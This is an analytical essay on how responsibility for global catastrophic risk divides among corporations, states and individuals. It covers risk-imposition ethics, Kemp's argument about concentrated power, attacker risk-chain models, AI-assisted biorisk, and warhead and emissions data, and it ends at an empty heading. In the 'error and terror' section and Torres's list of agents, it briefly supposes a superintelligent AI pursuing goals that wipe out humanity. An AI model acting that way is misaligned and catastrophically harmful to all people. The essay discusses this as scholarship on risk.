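# Who is responsible for large-scale technological risk: corporations, states and how responsibility is divided between them

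## What it means to be responsible for a risk

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms human well-being worldwide. "Seriously" has no sharp threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). The U.S. Code defines the risk more vaguely, in terms of events consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and uses a separate term, "existential risk", for outcomes that would end in human extinction.

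In 2022 the US Congress ordered an expert assessment of six such hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural or from synthetic biology) and supervolcanoes. People disagree about the list. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) reads the finished assessment as treating climate change as a grave danger to localities and regions but not an existential one. Much depends on the threshold used, however. One benchmark the assessors borrowed for a catastrophic health risk was the death of a quarter of the population, about 2 billion people worldwide. That is two hundred times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure, so a hazard could easily meet their threshold but not this one.

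Asteroids and volcanoes are natural risks, but people make or extract nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Most of the capacity to do so lies with a small number of companies and governments. Some therefore argue that these institutions bear primary responsibility for global risk. Judging that argument requires knowing what "responsible" means in it, because the word has several meanings and an institution can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

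### One dam, several kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart showed that "responsible" has several meanings with a story about a reckless and incompetent captain whose ship sank. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) retells it, the story uses the word to describe the cause of the sinking and the captain's competence, duties and liability. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent (2010) later separated six concepts and traced several common disputes about responsibility to the relations between them. A dam is a better example for large technological risks because they involve many parties, while Hart's story has only one person in it.

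Suppose a company builds a dam under a government licence. An insurer covers the dam, and a town on the hillside buys the power. Five thousand people live downstream on the valley floor and would drown if the dam gave way. Before granting the licence, the ministry learned from its geologists that there was a fault in the rock, but it told no one, so the company built in good faith. The dam collapses during a wet spring.

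*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to a harm or a risk, whether or not one is to blame. The company is causally responsible because it built the wall and filled the reservoir, and so is the town, because its money made the project worthwhile. The rain is causally responsible too, which suggests that causal responsibility implies little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well be blameless, and the company is in much the same position.

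*Backward-looking responsibility* means being open to blame or sanction for what one has done. *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (Placani and Broadhead, 2024) lists the conditions that most philosophical accounts share in some form. The party must be a moral agent, have contributed to the outcome, have had control over its conduct, have known what it was doing (or should have known), and have done something wrong. Philosophers disagree about what each condition requires and whether all of them are necessary. On any version, the ministry seems more blameworthy than the company, provided that a ministry can be a moral agent, which is a large and separate question.

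*Forward-looking responsibility* is the task of preventing or reducing a harm that may still happen. It often comes with a role. Placani and Broadhead's example is a supermarket's night manager, who must make sure the shelves are full by morning. If a careless clerk drops the pallets, the manager is still responsible for the shelves. Similarly, if the dam's licence assigns maintenance of the wall to the company and the sirens and evacuation to the town, then the town is responsible for getting people out as the water rises, though nobody would blame it for the fault in the rock.

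Two more senses concern what happens to the parties afterwards. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and here it extends to the insurer, whose only involvement was selling a policy. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A minister who took office a month before the collapse and had never heard of the dam must still explain the ministry's actions to parliament, and may lose the job.

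When the company's lawyer says the company was not responsible for the flood and a survivor says it was, they may both be right. The lawyer means that the company was not to blame, while the survivor may mean that it caused the flood or had a duty to look after the wall. Arguments about oil companies and AI developers also go wrong because people use "responsible" in different senses.

### The dam that never fails

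Suppose instead that the dam never collapses. It stands for eighty years without flooding anyone, and then engineers dismantle it. All that time, the people in the valley lived with a chance of drowning that other people had created. Did anyone wrong them?

Philosophers use the term *risk imposition* for exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It is harder to analyze than harm because there is no victim to identify and no damage to measure. But the subject is unavoidable, because when a company decides whether to build something, any harm is still only a possibility.

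A decision to take a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of an engineer who has to decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the chance of collapse is 50%. The engineer does nothing and the bridge holds. If only the outcome counts, this was the right decision, which hardly anyone believes. Judging by the outcome is also useless as guidance, because the engineer could not have known which decision was right until the transport had crossed.

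Professional risk analysts define risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to an influential 1975 reactor safety study. If a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and its failure would kill all 5,000 people in a town, the risk is half a death per year. Risk-benefit analysis adds the rule that imposing a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, calculated this way. Under this rule, a company may build the dam if cheap power is worth more to the town than half a life a year.

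Hansson has two objections that bear on catastrophes, one of which is about averages. If compulsory seat belts bring a region's expected road deaths down from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because there are so many accidents that chance evens out. Chance doesn't even out for a single dam, which in any given year kills either nobody or 5,000 people. Pooling decisions about many dams would restore the average, but Hansson points out that some events, such as a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, are too big to even out across all the decisions humanity will ever make.

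His other objection is that the sum leaves out whose life is at stake, so a large enough gain for the town can justify any danger to the valley. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so sending in the repairman minimises expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do this because it is unfair to one individual.

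If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, it is hard to say how much risk violates it. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm would itself violate the right. If any probability does, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. If only probabilities above some threshold do, someone has to justify the threshold, and Nozick noted that traditional theories of rights have no such cut-off for small harms, since stealing a pin is still stealing. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't solve the problem, because one villager could veto the dam, a neighbour could veto another villager's coal stove, and so on until nobody could do anything.

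Hansson therefore starts from a right that other considerations can override, and asks when someone may expose other people to risk. He calls this the *exemption problem*. He tries a series of rules, revising each to fix its faults. Allowing a risk whenever it brings a greater benefit to somebody would let the town impose the dam's risk on the valley for the town's own benefit. Requiring a greater benefit for each exposed person would stop nearly all technology, since a stranger's driving does nothing for me. Letting people exchange the same risk would permit driving, because I may endanger you as you endanger me, but not the dam, because the valley has no dam above the town. So Hansson lets people trade different risks. The valley accepts the dam, the town accepts the fumes of a factory whose goods the valley buys, and each gains from the whole arrangement. Even this would permit a society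 in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only marginally better than it would outside society. He therefore adds fairness to his final rule, under which a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

The company has to show not only that the dam is worth having, as in risk-benefit analysis, but also why it is acceptable for this particular person to live below it.

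Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and most of the remaining difficulty is in deciding what counts as "equitable". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, an article in Ethical Theory and Moral Practice, raises a more basic challenge. It examines two ways to keep the right from forbidding ordinary activities. Defenders can set a threshold of probability, or they can allow people to infringe the right as long as they compensate. The article finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone produces an adequate account of the threshold. Nobody has produced one that is generally accepted. Steigleder thinks a theory of rights can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but he conceded in *Risk and Rights* (2012) that work on the question had not got beyond philosophical sketches.

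That is a real gap, but it matters less for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. The paralysis objection depends on the millions of small risks people impose on each other every day. Asking a few dam builders or weapons laboratories to justify themselves to the people they endanger would not stop ordinary life. Fossil fuels are a harder case because almost everyone burns them. Hansson's rule also has trouble with worldwide dangers. They affect people who gain little or nothing from the activity, including people not yet born, and it is hard to see what system of exchange includes them.

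### When no court is left

For ordinary dangers, societies have a workable compromise in which people may take a risk but must pay if it goes wrong. Endörfer argues in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy that banning highly beneficial but risky activities outright would often sacrifice too much, and that requiring compensation for the people they harm is likely to be a very large part of any acceptable middle way. The dam fits this compromise well enough. If it fails, survivors and relatives sue in a court in the capital, and the insurer pays.

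Every part of that depends on the disaster being small compared with the society around it. Put the dam above the capital and the flood takes the court, the insurer's head office and the company too. The U.S. Code already describes incidents that may exceed the resources of state and local government and private authorities, and interrupt government badly enough to threaten national security. In such a case help can still come from outside the affected area. A global catastrophe might leave no outside. (A company too poor to pay for the damage is a problem for the law long before that point.)

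Money cannot make up for every loss. In a chapter on human gene editing that Placani and Broadhead summarise, Madeleine Hayenhjelm identifies losses that cannot be compensated even in principle, and argues that responsible risk-taking means avoiding them unless there are extraordinary reasons not to. Extinction would be the clearest example, because nobody would be left to compensate.

Punishment may also be of no use after a large enough catastrophe. The philosopher Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that punishment is only a way of giving people motives for the future, not of paying back past wrongs. But there may be no future conduct to improve, and if the purpose is instead retribution, the older idea, there may be no culprit alive to punish. The threat of punishment could still deter a company beforehand, but only if the company believes that somebody would be around to carry it out.

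Backward-looking responsibility still has some use. Authorities can fine the company for a blocked spillway before any flood happens, while the company can still pay. But then they are holding it responsible for imposing a risk, which is justified only if imposing the risk was wrong in itself. For the largest dangers, then, we have to rely mainly on forward-looking responsibility, that is, on who inspects the wall, who repairs it, and who can refuse the licence.

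### Whose cost, and whose job first

If left alone, the company may have little reason to take that job seriously, because the danger to the valley is an *externality*, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The price that the company and the town agree on for power covers concrete, wages and the insurance premium, but not this danger. Suppose each death counts as a loss of $4 million, so that half an expected death per year comes to $2 million a year. Suppose also that a bigger spillway would remove nearly all the danger for $1 million a year. The spillway is clearly worth building, even on the arithmetic that Hansson distrusts, but the company would be paying for other people's safety. Unless someone makes the company bear the valley's loss or orders it to build the spillway, it saves money by not building it.

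This is one reason to call the company's responsibility *primary*. The party with primary responsibility must act or answer first and most, but the others still have a share. The ministry still has to inspect, the town may have to pay more for its electricity, and voters have to care whether the ministry does its work. Placani and Broadhead make a similar point about climate change: states and multinationals are sometimes uniquely placed to act because of their capacity, but individuals still have a part in getting governments to act and in holding them to it.

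"First" and "most" can also refer to different parties. The ministry may have to act first, by withholding the licence until the spillway is in the plans, while the company bears most of the cost. And a party can be primary in one sense of "responsible" but not in another: the insurer may owe the most money but have the smallest role in keeping the wall up. Anyone who assigns primary responsibility for global risk therefore needs to specify which kind they mean. Showing that a few institutions create most of the danger establishes causal responsibility, but concluding that they must do the most to prevent it requires further premises about what they control, know and gain.

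## The argument that a few institutions create most global risk

The first scholars of global catastrophic risk mostly worried about lone fanatics and careless scientists, rather than companies and governments.

### Error and terror

In his early-2000s book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees warned that new dangers might come less from governments than from individuals and small groups with advanced technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks divided sudden disasters into accidents and deliberate acts of destruction. *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) calls this approach "error and terror", a phrase taken from Rees.

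In cases of "error", researchers might accidentally release a virus they altered to understand pandemics, or programmers might give a superintelligent machine goals that lead it to wipe out humanity. "Terror" means malice, and Rees pointed to two sects that had already tried unconventional weapons, the Rajneeshees in 1984 and Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s. He expected that thousands or even millions of people might one day be able to make a biological weapon, because the equipment is the same as for ordinary medicine and farming. With that many people able to make one, a single mad or careless person could cause a catastrophe.

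In *Agential Risks* (2016), Émile Torres complained that scholars had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly studied who might use them. If one world has many technologies that could end its species but gentle inhabitants, and another has only one such technology but warlike inhabitants, someone who counted only the technologies would wrongly pick the first world as the more dangerous. To identify dangerous users, Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button. Only a person who wanted everybody else dead and did not mind dying too would press it. Most terrorists would not. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants to change the world and so needs it to go on existing.

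Torres listed five types of agent who might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, people with private grudges (such as the Columbine school shooters), ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. States generally want to survive, so Torres included them only because one might impose a permanent world dictatorship. A later version of the list, which Jones summarises, has four human types and no states. It adds "misguided moral actors", such as people who believe that only suffering matters and conclude that it would be best if nobody existed.

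The button test sorts agents by what they want, so it can help identify terrorists, but it misses oil companies and missile commands, which would not press the button. If the danger comes mainly from organisations that create it while pursuing something else, the test excludes the parties we should be examining. Torres's own discussion of error supports this point. Torres thought that far more agents could destroy the world by accident than on purpose, and the actual accidents in the paper involve institutions. The 2009 swine flu may go back to a laboratory mistake in the 1970s, and a US government laboratory once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly bird flu.

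### Kemp's case, premise by premise

In "Agents of Doom", a 2021 essay for the BBC, the Cambridge societal collapse researcher Luke Kemp traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power" (quoted by CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk research). FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can build a nuclear weapon in a backyard and that no individual's way of life noticeably changes the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Only very large actors have the money, the power and the years of work without interference that such things require: the military-industrial complexes of several countries, the fossil fuel industry and the big technology companies. They keep the profits while the public bears the possible harm. They accept the risk because they want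 profit and have rivals, though none of them wants to ruin the world.

*Goliath's Curse* (2025) places this argument in a history of the state. Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a society built from hierarchies that some people enforce on others by violence. In an interview about the book on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said three conditions helped the first Goliaths form: a resource that rulers could see, steal and store (such as grain, but not yams); weapons that a small group could monopolise, such as bronze swords; and land that people could not easily leave. He thinks data, nuclear weapons and mass surveillance now play similar roles. Such hierarchies attract people who want status, and the resulting institutions behave worse than the people in them. Kemp asks listeners to picture ExxonMobil, the United States or Russia as a person who boasts constantly, distrusts the neighbours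 and stockpiles weapons. Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* quotes his conclusion that "this is not about all of humanity creating these threats".

Kemp cites research finding that more inclusive and democratic societies coped better with past shifts in climate, and that more democratic states recover better from natural disasters today. This is a good reason not to want an oligarchy in charge during a crisis, but it doesn't show who creates the hazards. The argument that a few institutions create most of the risk therefore has to rest on the modern examples.

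Written out in order, the argument is:

1. Technologies that could cause a global catastrophe take very large resources to build and run.
2. Only a few institutions have those resources.
3. Those institutions chose to build the technologies.
4. They gain from the technologies, while other people bear most of the danger.
5. A party that chooses to endanger others for its own gain should act first and answer most for the danger.
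6. So these few institutions bear primary responsibility for global risk.

The conclusion depends on the fifth line, which is easy to leave unstated. That line is a moral principle, so data can't establish it. Hansson's rule for imposing risks comes close to it, but "should answer" is easier to defend than "should answer *most*", which requires a comparison with everyone else who contributed.

The claims about resources and who has them are factual, and better figures could refute them. Who gains and who is in danger is also factual, although calling the split unfair is a moral judgement. Jones's example is climate change, where the poorest countries have emitted least and tend to be the most vulnerable. Whether the institutions *chose* is only partly factual. The United States did build an atomic bomb, for example, but a party deserves blame for a choice only if it was capable of choosing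 and had a real alternative. Companies and governments often reply that a rival would have gone ahead anyway.

Kemp tries to show that there were alternatives by imagining different people in charge. He imagines a jury of randomly chosen citizens sitting above Exxon in the 1980s, when by his account the company buried its own climate research. He also imagines a jury of American plumbers, nurses and farmers deciding in 1945 whether to go ahead with the first atomic test. Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb by then and, as Kemp tells it, scientists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere. He is confident that both juries would have refused. This is plausible for the Exxon jury, because its members would have had children and no shares to protect. I am less sure about the atomic test, if only because the country was still at war with Japan and a jury might have accepted a small chance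 of disaster to end the war quickly.

The podcast's host, Nate Hagens, objected that fossil fuel companies are "the pushers", but "we're the users", and we like the convenience. Kemp replied that 3M and DuPont were aware in the 1970s that PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, might cause cancer. Customers who didn't know this can hardly share the blame. This argument is weaker for petrol, because drivers have known about global warming for decades. A better answer is that one driver has almost no control over total emissions, while an oil company or a government has considerable control. Users still share causal responsibility, as the town did with the dam, but the institutions can have the larger duty to act.

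### Why long chains favour the strong

Biological attacks test the premise about resources most severely, because the tools are relatively cheap and there are many possible attackers. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones pose the greater risk. They model an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. FJehn describes the steps as working out how to kill on a large scale, making and testing the weapon, evading capture, and spreading the weapon around the world.

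An actor's chance of completing each step of an attack rises with its power, which means roughly money, skill and equipment. The rise follows an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors nearly always fail, very strong ones nearly always succeed, and extra power helps most in between. The model treats the steps as independent, so an actor with chance p at each of N equally hard steps completes the attack with probability pᴺ. Power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. If n actors have the same power, the expected number of successful attacks from them is n × pᴺ.

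Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 weak actors and 10 strong ones each attempt an attack that requires six steps. A weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step and a one in a million chance of completing all six (0.1⁶), so the 10,000 together yield 0.01 expected successes. A strong actor has a 70% chance of completing each step and about a 12% chance of completing all six (0.7⁶), so the ten together yield about 1.2. The strong actors account for more than 99% of the expected successes, even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one.

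| Illustrative case | 10,000 weak actors | 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, chances of 10% and 70% | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Six steps, chances of 30% and 90% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Three steps, chances of 10% and 70% | 10 | 3.4 |

Chances of 30% for the weak and 90% for the strong represent a case in which technology has made every step easier for everyone. This helps the weak far more, because they had more room to improve and the improvement compounds over six steps. If only the weak improved, they would match the strong at about 22% per step. In the three-step case, technology has removed half the steps without making anyone more skilled, and the weak again overtake the strong.

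*Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same result in general form, finding that a powerful actor is the more likely perpetrator, but that weaker actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest is the main limit. Even if 10,000 weak actors were certain to succeed at five of six steps, a one in 100,000 chance each at the remaining step would mean only 0.1 expected successes among them all.

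This supports Kemp less than it might seem to. The model compares actors who attempt an attack, but doesn't estimate how many powerful actors would want to. A powerful actor also doesn't have to be a company or a state, since the paper's full title mentions disgruntled postdocs too. FJehn infers that most current risk from malicious actors depends on their place inside institutions that concentrate resources, which is plausible but adds an assumption about where their power comes from. Several of the dangers on Kemp's list don't involve an attack. In one way this strengthens his case, because the work of an oil company or a government weapons laboratory is legal, so it doesn't have to evade capture.

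### Will without means

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, looked for terrorists with both the will and the capacity to destroy humanity. They reason that among 8 billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to. But destroying humanity would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group needs a shared ideology. Few ideologies advocate killing everyone. The most likely candidates are sects that think a corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can begin, environmentalists who regard humanity as a disease, and people who believe in reducing suffering at any cost, though no violent group has explicitly adopted that last view.

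Groups that wanted to cause a global catastrophe have fallen far short of the capacity to do so. Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for making earthquakes, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. It is also doubtful that the group wanted to cause a global catastrophe. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded, according to FJehn, that they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan.

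Kallenborn and Ackerman think an engineered pathogen is the only existing weapon capable of threatening humanity that terrorists could even plausibly make and use on their own. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons to do so, so they would have to set off a state's arsenal by breaking into its command systems, faking a missile warning, or staging an attack and framing a rival. They might also sabotage a defence, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, which would take modest skill but matter only if an asteroid were on its way. An ordinary attack could also do its worst damage indirectly, for instance by leading frightened governments to halt research that the world later needs in a pandemic. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though it could in theory.

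That conclusion is about extinction and the collapse of civilisation. A pathogen that killed 10 million people would meet Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe without coming close to either, so small groups could matter more for global catastrophic risk than the paper suggests. The nuclear routes, however, support Kemp's argument, because terrorists can only set off an arsenal that a state has built and kept ready to fire.

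### When small actors get better tools

The strongest objection is that the argument's first premise is going out of date. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mainly because of technological limits. It argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, which AI could bring about. On this view, most of the risk from biological weapons comes from many actors with few resources.

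Biotechnology was already moving this way before AI became a concern. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "deskilling", in which gene editing, fast sequencing and made-to-order DNA reduce the training the work requires. In 2017 a small company, Tonix, synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans. School and university students now enter an annual competition with projects that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have managed a few years earlier. Experts disagree about how far deskilling goes. Some point to persistent technical obstacles, while the US National Academies acknowledged in a 2018 study that most of the bottlenecks could be overcome in time.

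There is less evidence about what AI has changed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is harder still to know whether AI is lowering them. FJehn mentions the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, which grew out of "efilism", an ideology opposed to bringing new life into the world. The bomber is about as close as a real attacker comes to Torres's button-presser, and used a conventional weapon. But one bombing is little evidence of what a similar attacker could do with better help.

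Some specialists think the lone attacker already gets too much attention. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk chain model. They welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but complain that people in the field focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pay too little attention to states and terrorist groups. They may well be right that states and terrorist groups are neglected, but this doesn't show that lone actors are harmless.

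The objection therefore rests more on where the technology is heading than on past attacks. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because AI has advanced quickly since Kallenborn and Ackerman warned that it might lower the barriers considerably. The risk chain suggests watching whether AI makes the hardest steps easier. A model that explains how to make a pathogen matters much more if attackers mainly lack that knowledge than if their main difficulty is growing and spreading the pathogen.

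FJehn replies by asking who would build the doomsday button, as well as who might press it. A weapon that is both highly destructive and easy to obtain is more likely to come from an AI company, a biosecurity facility or a defence firm than from an amateur. This reply is strong for advanced AI, because a few companies train the most capable models and decide what to release and with what safeguards. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. The reply is weaker for biotechnology, where the methods have many beneficial uses and quickly become commonplace, so no single institution may have been able to keep them from people who would misuse them.

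Even where the reply works, it changes what the institutions are responsible for. A person who releases a plague is more to blame for it than the company whose model helped, unless the company knew what would happen. The company's duty is to take precautions while it still controls the tool. The forum post attributes most of the risk to weak actors, but the measures it recommends are jobs for companies and governments: screening orders for synthetic DNA, better safeguards on AI models and more government spending on intelligence. So the objection, if correct, would weaken the claim that a few institutions create most of the risk, but those institutions would still have to do most of the work of preventing it.

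Rees once suggested that an oppressive police state might be the "least-bad safeguard" against people with the means to kill millions, though he found the idea deeply unpalatable. Kemp fears such a state. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk suits the interests of elites who contribute to the danger, and that its recommendations could do more harm than good. A theory can suit powerful people and still be true. But if fear of small actors leads governments to build mass surveillance, that surveillance will add to the concentrated power that Kemp considers the main source of risk.

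### Agents and systems

Jones thinks that looking at institutions is better than looking at individuals, but that it still leaves out catastrophes for which no single person or small group is responsible. She describes a body of work on such catastrophes. Karin Kuhlemann, for instance, wrote in 2019 about slow damage to shared goods, which has no "villainous or blundering agents" to blame. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg separated latent risks, where people do damage without knowing it, from commons risks, where they know and carry on. Burning coal was a latent risk before scientists understood global warming, and is now a commons risk.

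Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a similar change across the field, from studying single hazards to studying how hazards and weaknesses combine. In one example, a moderate volcanic eruption becomes a global problem because it happens near a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables. The harm therefore depends partly on where people chose to put the cables.

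Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) divide vulnerabilities into those that exist because of human nature or our place in the universe, those that come from inaction, those that come from inadequate or misdirected action, and those that someone created on purpose. Only the first kind has no agent behind it, which helps to show how much of a "system" is somebody's doing. Sundaram and Mani are more doubtful, and say it is almost impossible to know who the duty-bearers for global catastrophes would be, because such events have not happened yet. This seems too pessimistic, because we know who owns the nuclear warheads even if it may be unclear who would have to manage the aftermath of a nuclear war.

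Jones argues that systems shape people's incentives and opportunities, although people can also change the systems. If an oil executive refuses to drill, the board can hire another one. Replacing people therefore does little unless the incentives change too. This makes it harder to blame any one person and more important to ask who sets the incentives. Often the institutions Kemp accuses set them, because governments write the tax rules and grant the licences, and companies lobby over both. Kemp's account is also partly about systems, since he thinks rivalry traps institutions in behaviour that is bad for everyone. Individuals still matter within these systems. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people in power, such as Hitler and Stalin, have done some of the worst harm in history, and FJehn suggests screening for such people much as high-security laboratories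 do.

Jones also asks who gains from the remedies and who is endangered by them. Hydroelectric reservoirs have forced already marginalised communities from their homes, and the use of food crops for ethanol has raised food prices for the poor. A government or company that reduces a global risk can therefore impose new risks on people who did little to create the old one, and it owes them the same justification that the dam's builders owed the people living in the valley.

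## How concentrated the sources of risk are

The argument's second premise is that only a few institutions have the resources to build technologies that endanger the world. One test is to rank the holders of each technology by size and count how many it takes to reach half of the world total. It takes two states for nuclear warheads, at most four companies for AI computing power, and 32 companies for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. The warhead figure is reliable, but the AI and carbon figures depend a good deal on what one counts.

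### Warheads

Nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States hold almost 86% of the total. The country estimates below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who have since updated them for 2026. The list of who may order the use of nuclear weapons comes from *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019).

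| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads | Who may order their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | President |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | President |
| China | 620 | 620 | Central Military Commission, under the president |
| France | 290 | 370 | President |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Prime minister |
| India | 190 | 190 | Political council, under the prime minister |
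| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Committee of the National Command Authority |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Prime minister |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Supreme leader |

Most of these governments publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. The two tallies share their lead authors, so their agreement isn't an independent check. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600. The difference between that figure and the tallies' estimates is too small to change the ranking.

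Control is even more concentrated than ownership. A US president can order a nuclear strike at any time and for any reason, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) explains. In 1962 President Kennedy asked his military advisers whether he could order an attack without first consulting the defence secretary or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they told him he could. In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to check any emergency order with him or Henry Kissinger first, though he had no legal power to intervene. The rule has not changed since. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but the bills in Congress to restrict first strikes have few supporters.

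Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. A president cannot fire a missile alone, because officers along the chain of command have to authenticate the order and turn keys, and every nuclear-armed state except North Korea claims to require two people at certain points. Some of those officers might refuse an unexpected order. Less is known about other countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that Pakistan's civilian-led committee would actually make the decision, given the army's power. It also cites a report that Israel's leaders must deliberate with other senior figures, but Lewis and Tertrais tentatively list no collective deliberation for Israel.

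Nuclear weapons therefore fit the premise very well. But a warhead count measures destructive capacity, not the chance of war. North Korea has about 0.5% of the world's warheads, but its share of the risk may be much larger. If its leader fears that an attack would begin with an attempt to kill him and destroy his arsenal, he has a strong reason to fire first.

### From barrels to tonnes of carbon

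Governments usually count greenhouse gas emissions by country. The Carbon Majors database, which Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute released in 2013, counts them by the company that extracted the fuel. InfluenceMap, a think tank, now runs the database, and its *Methodology* explains the calculation. To avoid counting the same barrel twice, analysts start with a company's net production, which includes only its own share of joint ventures and excludes fuel it buys from others to refine or resell. They multiply this by a standard emission factor, which for oil is 371.4 kg of carbon dioxide per barrel after a deduction for oil that ends up in products such as petrochemicals. Then they add the company's direct emissions from flaring, venting and methane leaks.

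A company that pumps a million barrels of oil a day produces 365 million barrels a year. Burning that oil releases about 136 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the company's direct emissions add the equivalent of another 10 million tonnes. Nearly all of the total, about 146 million tonnes, therefore comes from other people's engines and boilers. Across the whole database, about 88% of emissions come from the use of products that the companies sold, according to InfluenceMap.

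InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, published in January 2026, links 32 companies to over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024, down from 38 companies five years earlier. Mergers explain part of the change, but the biggest producers have also expanded. Emissions are still much less concentrated than nuclear warheads. Russia has 44% of the warheads, while Saudi Aramco, the largest producer, accounts for 4.28% of global emissions, so no single company could come close to stopping climate change by closing down.

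Of the 20 largest emitters in 2024, 17 were under state control. Sixteen were state-owned companies, and the other was China's cement industry, which the database lists as a "nation-state producer". That category covers countries where companies play little part or have left too few records, such as the Soviet Union. ExxonMobil, the largest emitter among investor-owned companies, ranked thirteenth.

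| Share of global fossil and cement CO₂ | State-owned companies | Nation-state producers | Investor-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53.4% | 2.6% | 23.7% |
| Since the Industrial Revolution | 31.0% | 14.8% | 24.1% |

Historically, state-controlled producers account for 45.8% of emissions, nearly twice the investor-owned share. The choice of period makes more difference for individual companies. Chevron and ExxonMobil rank fourth and fifth in cumulative emissions, behind the Soviet Union, China's coal industry before 2005 and Saudi Aramco. This ranking matters to researchers and litigants who use the database to trace climate damages to particular companies.

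The breakdown by category has also changed as the data have been updated. In InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024), nation-states accounted for 36% of all the emissions traced, state-owned companies for 33% and investor-owned companies for 31%. On the same basis, the latest figures are roughly 21%, 44% and 34%. Most of the change is probably due to reclassification, because InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database 2023 Update* split national coal totals for China, Russia and four other countries into individual companies. The combined share of nation-states and state-owned companies fell only slightly, from 69% to about 66%.

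### Chips, models and laboratories

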